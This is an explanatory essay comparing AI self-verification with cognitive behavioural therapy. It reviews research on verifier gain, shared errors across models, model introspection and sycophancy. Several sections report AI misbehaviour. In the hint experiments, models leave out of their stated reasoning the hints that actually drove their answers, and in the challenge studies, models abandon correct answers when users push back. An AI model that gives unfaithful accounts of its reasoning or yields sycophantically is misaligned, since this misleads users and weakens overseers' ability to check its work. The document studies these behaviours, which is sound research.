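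This differs from the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured, since those models could often correct a mistake once it appeared in the user's message. A model that learned the wrong year would accept it no matter who wrote it, so it needs new information or a different critic.

### Verifier gain

The simplest job for a critic is to accept or reject answers. A program can have the author keep writing answers until the critic accepts one, and then show that one to the user. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure how much a critic contributes to such a system:

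verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − author's accuracy without a critic.

Suppose the author gets 60 out of 100 answers right. A critic that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones lets through 54 right and 12 wrong. Of these 66 answers, 82% are correct, so the verifier gain is 22 percentage points. Another critic also accepts 90% of the right answers but 80% of the wrong ones. It lets through 54 right and 32 wrong, so only 63% of accepted answers are correct and the gain is 3 points.

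The same calculation works with odds. If the critic accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

odds that an accepted answer is right = author's odds × t/f.

The odds that the author's answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance by the first critic multiplies these odds by 3, and acceptance by the second multiplies them by only 1.125. If a critic accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, its acceptance doesn't change the odds, however severe its comments sound.

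A critic can have high accuracy and still miss all of the author's errors. If the author is right 95% of the time, a critic that approves everything judges 95% of answers correctly but has a verifier gain of zero.

Verifier gain is calculated as if the author could keep trying indefinitely. Lu and colleagues compared it with the actual improvement in 144 pairings of author and critic, and it predicted that improvement better when they allowed ten attempts rather than three.

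### Self-checking in 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge. In their main comparison, 21 models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a smaller Llama) and answers from models in other families. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families.

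Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Similarity seemed to matter between models from different families too. Lu and colleagues used a separate program to measure how alike two models' solutions were, and found that the critic accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike.

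Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but Lu and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that reasoning models already check their work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that has already thrown out the mistakes it can recognize will find few more on a second check and will accept most of the wrong answers that remain.

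The mistakes that remain are ones the model's own checks have missed, so an outside critic would still be useful. A count of phrases also can't show how much of this checking worked. DeepSeek-R1, for example, checked the robe problem three times without changing anything.

Part of the pattern may also come from the measure itself, because verifier gain cannot exceed the author's error rate. An author that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any critic, while one that is right 40% of the time could gain up to 60. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong author, whereas the average across other families includes weak authors. Self-checking would therefore look worse for strong models even if no critic had a blind spot. This limit does not apply to the share of wrong answers that a critic accepts, although a strong author's mistakes may be harder for any critic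 to spot.

Lu and colleagues found some further evidence when they compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The trained versions solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers. They gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking answers from other model families.

Gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to check, as in the experiments by Stav and colleagues. Models improved more on mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

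### Own errors and hard errors

A critic may accept its own mistakes because it accepts nearly everything, or because those mistakes would fool any critic. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors once these two explanations are accounted for. Six models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation that did not reveal which model had written them. The statistical analysis controlled for how lenient each critic was in general and how hard each model's errors were to catch.

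All six critics were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. For example, a critic that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of comparable errors of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53. Labels can't explain the difference, because the critics weren't told which answers were theirs.

Jin and colleagues also hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem from scratch. In 79.0% of cases, it made the same error or one compatible with it, so the new attempt usually did not provide an independent second opinion.

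After five rounds of revision guided by the critic's verdicts, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of them, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the critic's approval.

These figures come from small open models and an unusually difficult checking task. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions about images than on general ones. The effect could be much weaker for code or arithmetic.

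The strength of the critic also matters. *PROVE* (2026) tested another method of checking answers about medical images. It scored critics by how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers. But GPT-5.4 was the strongest critic in the study. It scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored no more than 0.648 on theirs. Much of the improvement could therefore come from using a better model as the critic, rather than from using a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

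Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Hard2Verify* how easily an error that is hard to detect can look like a shared blind spot. They collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps, and the three models then graded the same steps.

Gemini's mistakes seem to have been subtle, and so harder for both Gemini and GPT-5 to catch. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models', which alone would suggest that it was blind to its own mistakes, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions and did better on its own. All three critics caught Claude's mistakes most easily, including Claude, which approved most steps regardless of who had written them.

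Pandit and colleagues also found evidence in favor of self-checking. On nearly every problem, each model graded a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would be equal, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. The weakest of the 29 critics in the wider study approved almost every step.

### Different models with the same mistakes

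A model from another company may still share the author's blind spots, because two models can learn the same false date from the same websites. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

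Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when the analysis accounted for company and architecture, so using a critic from a different company may help less as models improve.

Random choice is a low baseline, however. Many multiple-choice questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and it would attract people too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will also seem to share an error. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the models' training has in common. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the second model as a check, because that model approves the mistake either way.

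Adding more models doesn't remove shared blind spots. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

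Statisticians can express this loss as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a somewhat better figure for another panel, in which ten judges were worth 3.5, but neither a different model family nor a different style of prompt eliminated the shared errors.

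How much does it help to choose a critic from another family? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share accepted by both is 4%. That share rises to 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and to 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the critic accepts only 10% of false claims, the share falls to 6.3%. In this example, making the critic more accurate reduces shared errors more than making it less similar to the author.

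The two correlations in the example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them within and across model families for 15 open models judging fixed claims. They used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their activations. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced the number of false claims that both accepted. The result might differ for models that judge each other's answers, where Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated.

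A second model can still be useful when it is far from independent. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had small models read each other's answers and measured how improbable each answer was to the model reading it. On general-knowledge questions, this measure scored 0.73 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The answering model's uncertainty can't reveal errors it makes confidently. On trivia questions, however, that uncertainty sometimes worked better than the second model's measure.

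### What the same model can still catch

A critic with the author's weights can still approach the work differently by starting without the author's conversation, answering a narrower question, or looking at evidence the author did not use.

The easiest of these changes is to give the critic a fresh context. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes having the same model write answers in one context and evaluate them in another, to make the errors in the two contexts less correlated. This may help when the author's reasoning would sway the critic, but Jin and colleagues found that critics still favored their own errors in a fresh context.

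*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers weak support for this approach. Song planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews by the same model in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, and reviews by GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. Neither score differed significantly from the new-session score.

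The two models found partly different errors. One review from each together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its independence.

The data have serious problems. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because much of its text appeared inside the script that had written the files, and Claude's remaining reviews have no raw output to check them against. Nobody audited the program that matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors. It compared keywords with a Korean answer key, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

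The evidence is better for asking a narrower question. Jin and colleagues developed MirageCheck, in which the same model works in several separate contexts. The model first answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a question about the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on. In a new context, the model looks at the image and answers only that question. It then decides which of the two answers the observation supports.

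MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best other method. It was still a poor critic, with an accuracy of 61.2% when right and wrong answers count equally, where guessing would give 50%. In the five-round experiment, it mostly kept accuracy from falling. Accuracy went from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking but ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck.

The strongest results for a same-model critic come from Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 long office tasks, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets from folders of files. Each model made ten attempts at each task, then checked them with access to the files and a set of written procedures, but not the correct answers.

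The checking took place in two separate contexts. One looked for claims on which the attempts disagreed and searched the files for evidence to settle them. The other took claims on which all ten agreed and tried to refute them. A third context used both sets of findings to choose the best attempt and revise it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, while a third reports 120 million from the final version. The first checker finds that the final version replaced the draft. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, but the second checker finds in the source file that it should be in euros.

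This method raised average scores across five benchmarks by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude, compared with a single attempt. A version that combined the ten attempts into a new document without checking the evidence gained less than half as much. A critic with the same weights as the author can therefore find errors if it has something to compare the answer with.

Shared errors remained the hardest to find. On one benchmark, when all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. Zhang and colleagues examined the shared errors that the second checker had missed and found that it tended to stop checking where the author had. In about 70% of cases, it had checked an earlier, correct result, but the mistake came in a later step.

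Written advice on where to look helped. In a further experiment, Claude read graders' comments on its failures and used them to write new checking procedures. On unseen tasks, these raised its scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, compared with having no written procedures. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, Claude added a warning that a recalculation doesn't confirm a value just by matching earlier attempts. To write this warning, Claude needed the graders to tell it which of its confirmed values were wrong.

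### CBT without a therapist

Internet CBT programs make it possible to test whether correcting a thought always requires a second person. If it does, people should gain nothing from unguided programs, in which they work through the lessons and exercises alone. In guided programs, a therapist or coach supports them by phone, email or chat.

*Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* combined 34 trials of unguided programs for depression and found that people who used them ended up 0.31 standard deviations better off than control groups. The estimate fell to 0.22 after the researchers removed the least reliable trials and adjusted for unpublished ones. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* describes an analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues that found a similar effect of 0.27 in data from 3,876 people.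 These benefits are modest, but participants got them without anyone to point out what they had overlooked.

Guidance may make the programs more effective. In another analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, the odds of a clear improvement were 2.49 times as high with guided programs as in control groups. This figure can't be compared with the 0.27 for unguided programs, because the two analyses used different measures and trials.

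Trials comparing self-directed therapy with and without a therapist's guidance have mixed results. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a 2011 trial in which depression improved about equally in both formats. In another, guided participants were less depressed than unguided ones after four months but not after a year. In a third, neither format reduced anxiety, but more people finished the program when they received phone calls or emails.

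The last result suggests that guides may help mainly by helping people persist. According to *Coach-Facilitated Web-Based Therapy Compared With Information About Web-Based Resources*, coaches answer technical questions and offer encouragement, and it is still uncertain what makes coaching effective. A coach can do both without questioning any of the person's thoughts. The trials also measured symptoms, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so they test the therapist's outside view only indirectly.

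People who use an unguided program also draw on more than their existing beliefs. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* notes that CBT suits the internet because it has a standard structure, teaches people about the disorder and includes homework. When a student fills in a thought record alone, the form still asks for evidence against the thought, because its designers knew that people tend to leave that evidence out. Daily life then supplies facts that the student's beliefs did not produce, such as a quiz mark or a hello from the friend who walked past in the hallway the day before.

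VeriHarness gave its critic rough equivalents of both. The written procedures served as a workbook, and the files could contradict an answer much as a quiz result can. A model with only an instruction to check its answer has neither. Models with the same files and tools but no procedures achieved only about half of the improvement.

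## Whether a model can report its own reasoning

A critic can often examine only the author's own account of how it reached an answer. Therapists rely on similar accounts. When the student writes in a thought record that "I always fail" came to mind before the shame, the exercise depends on the student having noticed the thought and on the thought having caused the shame. Psychologists have good reason to doubt that people can reliably report such causes.

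### How people explain their own behavior

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

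In another of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or they liked the box.

People can also credit the wrong cause. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most didn't think of swinging one like a pendulum until Maier casually set a cord in motion. Fewer than a third later mentioned this hint. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

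Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the process behind a choice but report what they judge would plausibly cause it, so they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. Almost thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental program built on it.

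A thought record can be useful even if the student is wrong about the cause of the shame. The student can still see that "I always fail" is false by checking it against last year's passes. A new interpretation can even help when it rests on false information. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock but not for pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing.

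But if the shame came mostly from a parent's remark, correcting "I always fail" might not reduce it. This is one reason the thought record ends with the student rating the feeling again.

### Three kinds of report

Suppose a model answers a chemistry question after reading a note that a professor favors option B, and it chooses B because of the note. It could report on this in three ways:

- It could state a reason, such as a rule about acids.
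- It could state the reason that operated, which was the professor's opinion.
- It could detect an internal state, such as an unusual pattern in its activations that appears nowhere in the text.

A model can give a reason for its output through fluency alone, because it was trained on many explanations. Reporting the actual reason, or detecting an internal state, requires some connection between the model's words and what happened inside it.

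### Hints that go unmentioned

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Researchers can test it by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily honest.

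Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to reasoning models in general. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9%. Such rates depend partly on how they are measured. In earlier work, Young found that three automated methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

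The rates also depend on whether the judge reads the model's working or the answer it gives the user. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases from the same experiment and found that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate in Young's study, yet its working and answers diverged in 92.5% of cases.

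Young suggests that models recognize the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the working anyway. Either way, outside critics are at a disadvantage with many of the best-known models. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw working.

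### Useful text that explains nothing

Even the full working may not be an explanation. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments in which the content of the text mattered surprisingly little:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could do the job of readable working.
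- A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some models' working had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Deleting half the steps barely reduced performance.

Kambhampati compares a model's written reasoning to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Training could easily produce reasoning like this. R1-Zero's rewards, for example, did not favor reasoning that described how the model reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful written reasoning at all.

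These experiments show that text can help a model without being meaningful, but they don't show that a model's working is usually meaningless. When Silver and colleagues inserted mistakes into Llama 3.3 70B's working, its accuracy fell by more than half, so the model was clearly using what it had written. Young cites an experiment in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the effect varied greatly between tasks. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine accepted that results from small open models may not apply to the newest models.

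Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer probably depends on the type of problem. If a calculation is too long for the model to do without writing it down, the text is likely to contain steps that the model used. Deferring to a professor takes no written steps, so it can determine the answer without appearing in the text.

### Injected concepts

Models have learned from many examples of people describing their thoughts, so they can talk about their own inner states whether or not they can detect them. Experiments Anthropic published in 2025 address this problem by giving the model an internal state the researcher already knows. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a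 pattern that represented the word's concept. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. The model had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own output. Anthropic's released models claimed no injections in 100 control trials.

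Only a "yes" was therefore informative. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey also warns that models may invent details, such as how intense an injected thought feels.

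Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles Maier's useless hint. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's turn where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently used those activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word, so a researcher could alter them to make it report an intention it had never had.

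In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something is unusual is followed by a made-up story about what it is.

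*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this division. In Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injected concept and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms. Before chatbot training, the model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one (about 40%). Chatbot training seems to create the ability to detect injections and also to hide it. When the researchers disabled the trained model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the effect in a smaller Qwen model and looked for weaker signs of detection in the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

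It is less clear what the models detect. Injections can make a model agree to strange things. At one setting, Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In some trials in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B still often reported an injected thought, and they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart even when given "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer. A general sensitivity to anything odd would produce the same results.

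Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well, so a model could have succeeded without access to its internal state. Nisbett and Wilson similarly discounted people's accurate explanations because these rested on assumptions about plausible causes rather than on observation.

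Even if a model could detect unusual internal states, this would be of limited use for self-correction. A false date learned in training is part of the model's normal state, and so is a habit of deferring to professors. Either could cause a wrong answer without producing an unusual state to detect.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

Lindsey knew which concept the model should report. Therapists don't have this advantage, and neither did Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) when they treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch*. They asked the models questions from a list written for human clients, offered reassurance, and then gave them clinical questionnaires on anxiety, shame and other problems.

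Gemini compared its early training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and its later training to an adolescence with strict parents. Grok described lingering effects of its training. All three models that were scored had some scores above the thresholds clinicians use for people. Claude refused the client role and said it had no feelings to report.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models have stable self-models of distress, which they call "synthetic psychopathology", though they don't claim that the models suffer. As evidence, they point out that each model returned to the same few "memories" under many different questions, that these stories matched its questionnaire scores, and that the models differed from one another.

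Schulz and Scheuber want researchers to rule out the rival explanation, that the prompts call up a familiar kind of story. Anyone who knew how developers train models could easily write a therapy scene that presented training as childhood and safety tests as abuse. A well-written character also has consistent memories and matching symptoms, so consistency alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

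In a July 2026 revision, Khadangi and colleagues tested this further in 525 sessions. They put each question in a new conversation, asked for answers in the third person, and replaced the therapy session with a performance review. The models kept returning to training, evaluation and constraints. This is evidence that the stories don't depend entirely on a therapist's prompts or on a long conversation. But some questions invited these themes, which came up most in answers to a question about how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it.

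The distress was much less stable than the themes. In a further experiment, the interviewer used four styles for 25 sessions each and ended every session with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

| Interviewer's style | Average score | Moderate or severe anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% of sessions |
| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% of sessions |
| Neutral | 0.04 | None |
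| Declines emotional involvement | 0.00 | None |

The models recognized the questionnaire in every session. A person might admit more to a sympathetic interviewer than to a neutral one, so the models could have hidden their anxiety from the neutral interviewer. They could equally have performed it for the sympathetic one, and their answers don't show which they did. The psychiatrist who assessed Claude Mythos Preview faced the same difficulty, and resolving it would take evidence from inside the model.

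The results are therefore evidence of stable themes, but not of a stable state of distress. Anxiety scores were highest when the interviewer reflected and reframed each answer, as a cognitive therapist might, so CBT-style prompts that ask a model for its troubling thoughts may create the thoughts they are meant to correct.

### What a critic can repair

A critic can repair mistakes that appear in the text. If a model writes that 17 × 4 is 58, the critic can correct it without knowing how the model got that answer. The same is true of an invented citation or a conclusion that doesn't follow. If the model's written reasoning mentions the professor's note, the critic can have the note removed and the question asked again.

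But if the model chose B because of the note and wrote only about acids, the critic can only correct the chemistry. The model may then argue better for B, making the answer more convincing without changing what caused it. Asking the model to think harder about its reasons may not help either, just as people did not identify the cause when asked directly about the position of the stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by looking at people's choices rather than their explanations. Developers can similarly change one feature of a prompt, ask again in a new conversation and compare the answers. Christian and Mazor did this when they consulted a copy of the model that had never received a person's race or gender. The method is closer to a behavioral experiment than to a thought record. It doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge, but developers have to suspect the right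 feature before they can test it.

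## Whether a model revises to be right or to please

A client who drops the thought "I always fail" may have compared it with the exams they passed last year, or may have noticed that the therapist wanted them to drop it. The new thought is the same either way, but the difference shows when the therapist is mistaken, because a client who goes by the evidence will then disagree.

### Suggestion in therapy

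Suggestion is the risk that a client accepts an idea because of how the therapist presents it. Leading questions increase this risk. If a therapist asks, "Don't you think you failed because your parents put too much pressure on you?", the student may agree out of trust or politeness and adopt a new belief that is no better supported than the old one. The question "What was happening in the weeks before the exam?" lets the student bring up the illness without a hint.

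CBT therapists ask open questions and hold back their own conclusions, which helps guard against clients revising their beliefs just to please the therapist. Testing a belief together in a behavioral experiment also helps, because the result, such as the client's mark on the next quiz, doesn't depend on what the therapist hoped for.

A model faces a similar risk when a user asks, "Are you sure?" Unlike the truthful verdicts that Tao and colleagues gave their models, the question offers no evidence about whether the answer is right. If the user asks it after right and wrong answers alike, it gives the model no reason to change its answer, though it can still prompt the model to check its work.

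### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

Sycophancy means changing or shading an answer to match what the listener seems to want. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that it was common in commercial AI assistants. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), they traced it partly to human preference judgments, which rewarded agreement. Also in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models often dropped a correct answer when a user challenged it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?"

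That figure combines corrections with cases where the model gave in, so it doesn't show whether the models were being agreeable. Researchers can separate the two by challenging every answer and comparing how often right and wrong ones change. A model that simply complies would change both at the same rate, while a model that checks its answers would mostly change the wrong ones.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) did this with four small open models. Lee recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model write freely up to a limit, and recorded its final answer. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

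| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
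| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With the longer limit, both Qwen models corrected wrong answers on MMLU at more than three times the rate at which they abandoned right ones, so they were not merely complying. With a short limit, they had to answer before they had finished working, which hid most of these corrections. OLMo's accuracy may have fallen, although the drop is small enough to be due to chance. It corrected wrong answers at almost three times the rate at which it abandoned right ones, but 76.6% of its initial answers were right, so it had far more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct.

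Models may change wrong answers more often than right ones partly because they tend to be less certain of the wrong ones. A model that ignored the challenge and just answered again would also change more of its wrong answers, but Lee didn't include such a condition for comparison. Uncertainty doesn't explain all the changes, though, because Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

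A concession is a poor sign that a model will change its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Making a model less likely to change its answers doesn't solve the problem either. Lee shifted Qwen3-4B's activations in a direction associated with keeping right answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, at least with short replies.

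*Not One Belief* reached a less favorable result with short factual questions. Challenges without evidence made models drop correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. This may be because a model can often reason its way to a better answer from multiple-choice options but has nothing to work through again when it recalls a fact. The particular answer a user proposed swayed the models much more than the user's disagreement did, and a therapist who withholds the conclusion avoids that kind of influence.

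### Deleting the objection

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, added the comparison that Lee's experiment lacked. They replayed the same conversation to a model twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. In both versions, the user then asked for the answer again. The effect of the objection is the difference in how often the model changed its answer between the two versions.

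The comparison matters because some models change their answers without any pressure. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers when the objection was deleted. It had also rewritten nearly all its Codenames clues on review. A simple count of changes would have treated the changed answers as sycophancy.

Huang and Zhang tested 11 closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. In some versions, the user stated the opposite verdict. In others, the user questioned the answer without offering another. The two kinds of pressure worked on different models:

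| Model | Extra changes after a fairly confident opinion | Extra changes after a mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Across ten of the models, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero, so a developer who tested only "Are you sure?" would learn little about how a model responds to a user with a firm opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers under either kind of pressure. The effects were about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were divided from the start, which is also where an open question would be most useful.

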